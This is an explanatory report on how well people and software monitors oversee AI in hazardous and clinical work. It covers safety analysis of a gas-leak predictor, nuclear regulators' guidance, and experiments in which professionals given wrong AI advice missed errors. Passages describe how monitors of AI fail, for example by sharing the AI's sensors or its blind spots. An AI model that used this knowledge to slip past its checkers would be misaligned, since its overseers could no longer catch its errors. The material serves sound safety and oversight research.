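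The loss to prevent is an injury from burning hydrogen, and the hazard is leaked gas reaching a flammable concentration. The AI predicts whether the gas will reach that concentration in 200 seconds and warns the control room. Operators can then activate safety barriers, which may avert the emergency shutdown that happens automatically if the gas reaches that concentration. Managers write the procedures, train the operators and judge their work. The action to examine is the operator's use of a barrier.

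| How the action could be unsafe | What happens | How it could happen with every part working |
|---|---|---|
| The operator does not take it | Gas builds up and nobody responds | After many false warnings, the operator waits for a second sign |
| The operator takes it unnecessarily | The crew has to interrupt and restart a safe transfer | The procedure requires action on every warning |
| The operator takes it too late | Most of the 200 seconds have gone | The operator has to get a supervisor's permission |
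| The operator ends it too soon | Gas starts building up again | The warning clears because the barrier is working, and the operator thinks the leak has stopped |

In the first row, the AI was right and the screen displayed its warning. The operator drew a reasonable conclusion from experience, and a manager who counts interrupted deliveries may have encouraged it. A more accurate AI that gave fewer false warnings would help, and so would a rule that precautionary stops don't count against the operator. For the last row, the better remedy is probably software that keeps the barrier in place until the gas sensors, rather than the forecast, show that the air is clear.

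The automatic shutdown matters a great deal here because it does not depend on anyone's judgement, but it is independent of the AI only if the two use different gas sensors. Analysts can use STPA to find such connections, but not to estimate how likely each one is to cause an accident. An analyst who doesn't know how operators really work will also leave things out.

### Putting people into the risk equation

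The multiplier that Flehmig and colleagues proposed in December 2025 tries to add what STPA leaves out. They call it socio-technical alignment, or STA, and put it in front of the usual list of scenarios *s*, likelihoods *f* and consequences *c* (here *c* does not mean the cost of checking):

R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩}

STA would be estimated from three scores. The technical score covers how transparent the system and its developers are about the system's task and limits. The human score covers the operators' competence and trust, and the organisational score covers training and safety culture. An STA value below 1 lowers the estimated risk, and STA falls below 1 only if all three scores are good.

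Flehmig and colleagues argue that the monitoring software in their hydrogen example could increase risk, even though it lowers risk by the usual calculation. Their reason is that operators must now understand the monitor as well as the AI, and decide what to do when the two disagree. The argument is plausible, but the case study does not show that the monitor increases risk, and the researchers say that formal validation would need more rigorous empirical testing.

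The multiplier also has problems. Its scale stops at 2, but the miss rate in the mammogram example rose from 29% to 61%, a factor of 2.1. A value close to zero would make the calculated risk of almost any hazard negligible, so an organisation that overrates its own culture could use it to excuse a dangerous machine. An analyst could also count the operators' behaviour twice, since it already affects the likelihood of each scenario. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional equation can include such factors implicitly, but think analysts may then neglect them.

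Nuclear engineers have long had a more direct method. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the US nuclear regulator in 1983, gives formulas for the chance that one human action fails given that an earlier one has failed. For "high dependence" the chance is (1 + *p*)/2, where *p* is the failure rate with no dependence. If *p* is 29%, the formula gives about 65%, close to the 61% in the mammogram study. Swain and Guttmann wrote the formulas for human actions, not AI, and the match may be luck. Still, an analyst can include a dependent human check in the ordinary equation if someone has measured or estimated the dependence.

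Organisations can estimate how often reviewers miss the AI's mistakes. Stein recommends inserting deliberate errors into the material reviewers see and recording how many they catch. The AI's accuracy score and a count of how often staff agree with it cannot provide this estimate.

### What nuclear regulators recommend

In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published non-binding joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They expect the industry's practice of building "multiple independent and redundant layers of defence" to remain applicable to AI. They also warn that a person who has stopped monitoring a usually reliable AI is no longer an effective backup to it.

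The regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the system has. Engineers have time to verify the output of an AI that helps design a safety system before anyone acts on it. When an AI controls a plant directly, a person might be able to verify its output in principle but not quickly enough, so the system must either work properly or have a more robust backup.

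An apparently harmless tool can weaken a distant safety layer. In one example, an AI analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and puts extra demand on its safety systems. An assessment of the AI alone might class it as having little to do with safety.

The regulators also observe that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure within a system. The first term in the formula for missed cases is therefore often uncertain too. A hospital can estimate how often its AI misses cancers from past scans, but the estimate may no longer hold when the scanner or the patients change. The regulators propose getting reliability from the surrounding design instead, for example by having simple conventional technology restrict what the AI can do.

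Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) later commissioned a longer study from Adelard, a safety consultancy. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, data suppliers and connected equipment, before concentrating on the hazards of the AI component. It lists STAMP as one way to model such a system. The order matters because the severity of an AI error depends on the rest of the system. A false alarm is a nuisance if an operator can dismiss it, but dangerous if it automatically closes a valve.

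Adelard says that including a person in the loop is not necessarily sufficient, because the person must recognise when to intervene and still have time to reach a safe state. It adds that organisations often use a person as a "liability sink", somebody to take the blame for errors they may have no means of detecting. In the effort model, this raises *L* without raising *d*, because the threat of blame gives the checker a reason to look for errors but does not improve their ability to detect them.

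Software monitors can lack independence as well. A monitor that warns when the AI meets unfamiliar data has to learn what is familiar from the AI's own training data, so it inherits any gaps in that data. An AI's confidence score usually comes from the same model as the answer it rates, and Adelard advises against treating it as a probability. Copies of one AI tend to fail together, and retraining each copy on slightly different data does not help much if the requirements were wrong. Replacing a human check with a software check may therefore gain nothing if neither is independent of the AI.

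Adelard also describes a more independent arrangement, in which the operator makes a decision and the AI raises an alert only if its answer differs. For the most important findings, Stein similarly proposes that a qualified reviewer form an initial view before seeing the AI's output. Both arrangements take more effort because a person has to do the work every time, and Stein would not require an initial view for routine tasks.

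Regulators' practical experience is more encouraging than these warnings might suggest. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two proposed uses of image-recognition AI. They found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, and concluded that established risk assessment methods can still be used. In some cases they discussed, other steps in the work would partly make up for an AI error. People can also check a narrow system that marks a defect on an X-ray more easily than a general-purpose text generator. However, the project discussed planned systems and did not report results from working ones. ONR adds that companies will have to consider how relying on AI affects staff skills over the long term, especially where people must take over when it is unavailable.

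### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers may object that if human checks are as fragile as the calculations suggest, an organisation should spend its money on engineering rather than shift its attention from technology to people. Their usual guide, the hierarchy of controls, ranks ways of dealing with a hazard by how dependable they are. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, engineering controls such as machine guards, training and procedures, and finally protective equipment such as helmets. The higher measures rank well because they do not depend on somebody doing the right thing every time.

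The objection is largely right, and it implies that training people is no substitute for technical controls, even though those controls are not enough on their own. A course on automation bias does not make checking any easier, and people who take it will still face hundreds of correct outputs in a row. A physical limit on how far an AI can open a valve, by contrast, works just as well when the operator is tired.

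But the hierarchy ranks some organisational measures above some technical ones. Management can remove the hazard altogether by deciding not to use AI for a task. Ending a rule that turns every sepsis alert into an order for fluids is also a management decision. Some measures that look technical depend heavily on people. A confidence score, or an explanation that accompanies an AI's advice, protects nobody unless someone reads it and acts on it, so both belong nearer to a warning sign than to a machine guard.

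Engineering controls also have limits when the AI gives advice. An engineer can restrict a valve to a range in which every setting is safe. An AI that reads mammograms has no such range, because both "clear" and "suspicious" can cause harm when wrong. Adelard points out that tighter restrictions on an AI's output make the AI easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using it.

For advice of that kind, engineering can still protect the independence of the human check. A hospital that wants radiologists to judge an image before they see the AI's opinion can require this in a procedure, but a busy radiologist may skip it. The hospital can instead have the software withhold the opinion until the radiologist has recorded a judgement. This is an engineering control, but someone would think of it only after studying how radiologists use the software.

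## Experiments in which professionals are given wrong advice

In ordinary work, an AI's errors can be too rare for researchers to study how well people catch them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read lung tissue with an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). A volunteer who read 50 such cases would come across about one error.

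Researchers deliberately raise the error rate of the advice, either by planting errors or by adding extra cases that a real system got wrong. They keep the advice right often enough to seem worth following. Some studies then compare professionals' accuracy when the advice is wrong with their accuracy when it is right. The difference shows how closely their answers follow the advice, but it includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. Other studies compare accuracy on the same cases with and without the AI, which comes closer to measuring the harm alone.

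### Flight simulators and the role of attention

The design comes from aviation research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly a simulator in which some automated functions failed without warning and one display falsely indicated an engine fire. Most pilots shut down the healthy engine, and some later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) then gave students a simplified flight task. Students with a usually reliable automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students who had only the gauges missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. In 2000 the same group reported the benefit of personal accountability mentioned earlier.

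In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both omission and commission errors by where people direct their attention. Someone who has found an aid reliable looks less often at the raw information behind it, and so misses what the aid misses. People can also follow a wrong recommendation because they never look at the information that contradicts it, or because they look without taking it in. Checking less usually has no bad consequences, so the habit grows stronger.

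This differs from the effort model described earlier, in which people decide that checking is not worth the trouble. Someone who looks without taking anything in has already made the effort, so making the check easier would not help them much.

### Wrong ratings and missing flags

Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system would suggest a BI-RADS category for each mammogram. BI-RADS is a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, which doctors use to decide what to do next. In fact there was no working AI, and the researchers supplied the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the average experience of each group of radiologists.

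| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well with correct advice, so experience made a clear difference only when the advice was wrong. The very experienced group had just five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), so its 45.5% is a rough figure. But wrong advice cut even this group's accuracy by nearly half, which surprised Dratsch.

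The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines any gain from right advice with any loss from wrong advice, and the study cannot separate the two because it had no unaided readings. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the images correctly without advice, right advice raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. If they would have rated 40% correctly, right advice raised it by 40 points and wrong advice lowered it by 20.

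Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily swayed towards a more suspicious category than the image deserved. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern when an AI wrongly flagged blood vessels in brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's false flags. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, but it compared their readings with and without the AI, which the mammogram experiment did not.

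Wrong advice can change a professional's decision even when they rate the case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. Those cases would count as successes in an experiment that scored only the rating.

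*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports the eye-tracking study behind the earlier miss rates of 29% and 61%. The study used a commercial AI and its real mistakes. Ten breast-screening readers from the NHS, Britain's public health service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases it had flagged. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

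However, the readers did better with the AI than without it on healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged. Their median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI. Only two did so with the AI, although it had flagged three areas. Those flags had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

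Another explanation is that the readers became more willing to call any image normal. In the second round they recalled fewer of the women with missed cancers, but also fewer of the healthy women. Every reader used the AI in that round, so this change would look like an effect of the AI. It probably does not explain everything, because recalls fell by 32 percentage points for the missed cancers and by 18 for the false flags. Having half the readers start with the AI would have separated the two explanations.

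The eye-tracking results give the attention explanation some support. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. On the false flags, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images. The differences when the AI was wrong are small compared with the fall in sensitivity. They may understate the change at the exact spot of the cancer, or readers may have looked at the cancer without recognising it, as Parasuraman and Manzey's account allows.

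An earlier eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists, reported in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), suggested that AI may make them concentrate more on the suspicious parts of a mammogram. This helps if the AI has marked the right place, but it could make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

Taib and colleagues suggest that makers of these systems should set them to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false flags. With inexperienced readers this could do more harm than good, because false flags strongly influenced them in the other two experiments. Readers also took longer on cases with more flags, spending a median of 25 seconds on cases with none and 34 seconds on those with four or more.

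### Anchoring, time pressure and experience

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues studied how far people move towards an AI's answer. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit. The researchers planted no errors; the AI was a working cell-detection model that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

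The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. An overestimate can affect treatment, because a sample with too few tumour cells may give a false negative. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI. In another 29, someone switched from a wrong answer to a right one that agreed with the AI. By this count the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good, but on average the assisted estimates were closer to the true percentages.

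The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where this kind of error was impossible because the AI was right or the person had been wrong to begin with. The rate must have been higher among the cases where the error was possible. However, people who estimate cell percentages by eye often disagree with one another, and some would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second look without any AI. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so the 38 cases may include ordinary inconsistency. The researchers point out that an earlier review of medical decision support found comparable rates of 6 to 11%.

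Anchoring means giving too much weight to a piece of information because one has seen it, whether or not it deserves that weight. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × first estimate + *w* × AI estimate

A *w* of 0 means ignoring the AI, and a *w* of 1 means adopting its answer. The measured *w* was about 0.44. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would settle on about 29%. They would have only partly accepted the AI's answer, but their estimate would have crossed the threshold that decides whether the sample is suitable for the test.

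Moving towards advice is sensible in itself, because averaging two independent, equally good estimates is better than keeping either one. But people also moved towards the AI's estimate, although less strongly, when it was worse than their own first one, and this is evidence of a problem.

Some of the 0.44 may not reflect the AI's influence. If the pathologists had ignored the AI and just looked at each image again, their second estimates would still tend to be high where the AI's were high, because both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. The statistical model would count part of that agreement as weight given to the AI. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of analysis is harder to interpret when the person and the adviser see the same information.

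The ten-second limit raised the weight on the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful changes of mind with the limit and 19 without it, but the limit increased the wrong answers' average distance from the truth from 19 to 28 percentage points. A hospital that tracked only how often staff changed a correct answer would have missed this effect. However, each average comes from only 19 cases, and a countdown on every image is not much like a pathologist's usual time pressure, which comes from the number of specimens waiting.

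More experienced participants relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a total difference of 0.18 between people with under 5 years and those with over 15. Only two of the 28 participants had under 5 years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Lower reliance does not necessarily mean better judgement, since an experienced pathologist may also reject correct advice. Participants who felt more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident when they could see its answer relied on it more. Confidence in an assisted decision may therefore depend partly on whether the AI's answer matches it.

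### Misleading predictions and flawed diagnoses

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment with many more participants, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases. In some conditions, an early-warning algorithm showed the percentage likelihood that the patient would need emergency attention. In others, participants saw notes marking the relevant data, both the percentage and the notes, or no AI help.

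The participants then rated their concern for each patient on a scale of 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). They performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who turned out to have an emergency and low for those who did not. Participants did 53 to 67% better than with no AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

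Performance can fall by more than 100% when it is measured by how well people separate emergencies from other cases, though not when it is measured by the share of right answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unaided nurses rate their concern 3 points higher on average for emergencies than for other patients. If misleading predictions shrink that gap to zero, performance is 100% worse, because the ratings no longer distinguish the two groups. If the nurses end up 0.6 points more concerned about the patients who are safe, performance is 120% worse. The researchers report that participants mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

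The algorithm did badly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, so combining them could have let each correct the other's mistakes. But nurses who saw a misleading prediction lost their advantage on the cases where the algorithm most needed correcting. The researchers' further analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that they had not simply stopped trying. This fits the attention explanation better than the effort model.

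Morey and colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing. The tester chooses cases of varying difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. People work through them with and without the AI, and the tester reports how their performance changes as the AI's gets worse, instead of giving one average. The method is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and the researchers are developing software to make it easier.

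A simple calculation illustrates their objection to averages. If every case produced either a 60% gain from a good prediction or a 108% loss from a misleading one (the middle of each range), the AI would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. A hospital could buy a system on that basis and still have nurses overlook emergencies that they would have recognised unaided. An average is informative only if the two kinds of error do similar harm, but an unnecessary visit to a stable patient is much less serious than a missed emergency.

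The estimate of how people reacted is fairly precise because there were 462 participants, but ten cases are a small sample of the ways an algorithm can go wrong. Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, although the analysis took clinical experience into account.

Text from a language model might be easier to challenge than a percentage, because it contains reasons that a doctor can examine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this kind of advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, could use conventional references, and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the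 physicians got the original recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group given planted errors.

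These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect results on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. That estimate could be wrong if physicians who spotted one error became more suspicious of the remaining advice.

Like the mammogram experiment with invented ratings, this trial compared wrong advice with right advice. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show that the physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. The trained physicians remained vulnerable, but the trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

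### Wrong advice from people, and the effort of correcting it

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, and attributed the advice either to an AI or to a human expert. Wrong advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, a result Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. This suggests that the problem is not specific to machines. Radiologists in the experiment rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice still misled them.

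So at least part of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to follow wrong advice. This weakens any argument that people place special trust in computers, and means that a colleague's second opinion could mislead a doctor just as an AI's can. The two can still carry different risks in practice. A radiologist might ask a colleague about a few difficult images a day, while an AI can offer an opinion on every image. The same software may also repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, while colleagues are likely to make different mistakes.

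The design of the task, as well as the source of the advice, affects whether people accept wrong advice. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less with the task and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably. The participants were not professionals working in their own field, so the effects may differ in size in hospitals, but in many jobs correcting an error also takes extra work.

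The effort model described earlier included the cost of checking but not the cost of putting an error right. If a correction costs the checker *k*, checking is worth it only if

*q* · *d* · (*L* − *k*) > *c*

where the other letters have their earlier meanings. With the earlier figures, a correction that costs 20 raises the error rate above which people check from 3% to 3.75%, and one that costs 80 raises it to 15%. An employee who must rewrite a whole document after reporting a flaw in it has a strong reason not to look closely. An organisation could give the rewriting to somebody else, or accept a report that something is wrong without demanding a replacement.

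### From planted errors to working systems

The experiments differ in where the wrong advice came from and how much of it there was.

| Study | Source of the wrong advice | Share that was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Invented by the researchers | 12 of 40 cases | Right advice |
| Taib and colleagues | Real errors of a commercial AI, over-represented on purpose | 28 of 60 cases | Same readers without AI |
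| Morey and colleagues | An algorithm's predictions on selected cases | Varied by degree | No AI |
| Qazi and colleagues | Errors added to a language model's answers | 3 of 6 cases | Unaltered advice |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Real errors of a working model | Substantial errors on about half the images | Same people without AI |

All of these error rates are far above the 2.3% in the lung pathology trial, and the error rate greatly affects the total harm. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly with right advice and 19.8% with wrong advice. If those two figures stayed the same whatever the AI's error rate, the radiologists would get about 62% right overall at the experiment's 30% error rate and about 78% right with an AI that is wrong 2.3% of the time.

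That calculation assumes that people treat advice the same way however often the AI is wrong. If frequent errors make people suspicious, as suggested earlier, the experiments could overstate the total harm from wrong advice while understating the chance that a person misses any particular error.

Whether following the advice is a mistake also depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and an AI's errors are independent of the doctor's. If the AI is right 97.7% of the time, it is right in about 91% of the cases where the two disagree, so a doctor with no further information should usually defer to it. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, it is right in only about 37% of disagreements, and the doctor should usually keep their own answer. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had seen ten correct suggestions in a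 row, which gave them reason to expect an accurate AI. The same trust could improve the decisions of someone using a good system, even though it looks foolish when only the wrong suggestions are considered.

People can still do better than follow a fixed rule if they notice which cases the AI is likely to get wrong. This makes the nurses' results more troubling than the radiologists', because the algorithm failed on cases that people could judge well without it. AI assistance can also help overall. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the eye-tracking study appeared, the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of specialists.

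No patient's care depended on the answers in the experiments, so participants may have been less careful than they would be at work. Or they may have been more careful, because they knew researchers were studying them. They also used the systems only for a short time, so the results provide little evidence about someone who has worked with the same AI for a year and has learned where it fails or stopped checking.

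*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study that used real patients and real software errors instead of planted ones. The software had read the patients' electrocardiograms and wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Doctors accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The study does not show how many of those diagnoses the doctors would have got wrong on their own, but it does show that wrong automated advice can get past a doctor and affect a real patient's treatment.

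## Experiments and trials comparing people, AI and the two together

Experiments with planted errors show how much wrong advice misleads people, but not whether an organisation is better off with AI. Finding that out requires measuring how well people do a task alone, how well the AI does it alone, and how well they do it together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two such comparisons by one research team, which used the same procedure and AI of the same accuracy in both.

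| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People were 14 percentage points more accurate on hotel reviews with the AI's help, but the AI alone was 4 points more accurate still. On birds, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues use *human augmentation* for a result better than the person's alone, and *human-AI synergy* for one better than both the person's and the AI's alone. They suggest that people can tell when the AI is wrong only when they are good at the task themselves.

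The relevant comparison depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make a diagnosis, a hospital mainly needs to know whether the AI helps the doctor. If a website could let software remove fake reviews automatically, the 14-point gain over people alone is misleading, because the website would be paying people to work with the software and getting worse results than from the software alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro said that organisations tend to overestimate their existing systems, and recommended testing people, AI and the two together.

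### Hundreds of experiments pooled

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did as well as someone at the 74th percentile of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

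| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks, such as writing or making images, came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss on decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person creating something can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job and the person then chose an answer. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

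Comparing the combination with the better of people or AI alone is slightly unfair to the combination. Researchers pick the better one after seeing the scores, and in a small experiment the higher score is partly luck. The combination has only one score, so it doesn't get this advantage. This bias probably explains little of the loss where the gap between people and AI was wide, as it was for hotel reviews. An organisation may also not know in advance whether its staff or the AI will do better.

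The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. They may also have changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the 2022–23 studies on their own showed no overall effect, which raised the possibility that newer AI had closed the gap.

An update by the same team suggests otherwise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract their results, then checked samples of the agents' work. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Few researchers had tested the AI alone, so the second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments. Leaving out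 eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results on both comparisons. In 2024 the same researchers found no clear effect of dividing the work, but they had very few examples. The experiments that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways, so the pattern justifies testing divided work but doesn't prove that it helps.

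Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so the models it covers are often well behind the best available. Better models will not necessarily help human-AI combinations match the better of the two working alone. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks on which combinations fell furthest behind.

### Rejecting good advice

A person who always followed the AI would match its score. If a person has the final say and the pair scores lower than the AI, the person must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. A lower score than the AI's is therefore a sign of under-reliance, even if the person also accepts some bad advice.

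Goh and colleagues (2024) found a large gap of this kind among physicians working on written diagnostic cases. The trial had 50 physicians, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, and the comparison group could use conventional reference works. Sánchez reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Distrust may not be the only reason for the gap, because a physician who asks a chatbot one narrow question will not see the answer it would have given to the whole case.

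Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. On average, the history improved their judgements but the predictions did not. Compared with a statistically ideal reader, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist using the AI.

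Psychologists had already studied why people reject advice from software. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. They lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters, however, discounted the advice, which made them less accurate.

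These results are compatible because most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's had. People may therefore trust a new system at first and lose that trust after seeing it make a few mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people rejected correct AI advice and how often they followed wrong advice, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, detecting deepfakes and predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it disagreed with a person's first answer, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

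The AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of them and wrong in about 13. These rates can be used to estimate roughly how many errors each way of settling a disagreement would produce.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right AI answers rejected | Wrong AI answers accepted | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, after seeing the AI's advice | 13.9 | 2.6 | 16.5 |
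| A second person who has not seen the advice | 6.1 | 6.9 | 13.0 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

People who saw the advice made about five times as many errors by rejecting correct advice as by accepting incorrect advice. The balance could be different when people see the AI's answer before committing to their own, since they then have less to defend.

Berger and colleagues favour using a second person. This did better than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by up to 6.6 percentage points, but needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases. On average, it did no better than the AI alone. In about half the disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person sided with it without having seen its answer, presumably because the cases were hard for both.

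*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant that listened to consultations and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and had the assistant in 140 of them, chosen at random. The doctors listed up to three diagnoses for each consultation. After statistical adjustment, the list included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it.

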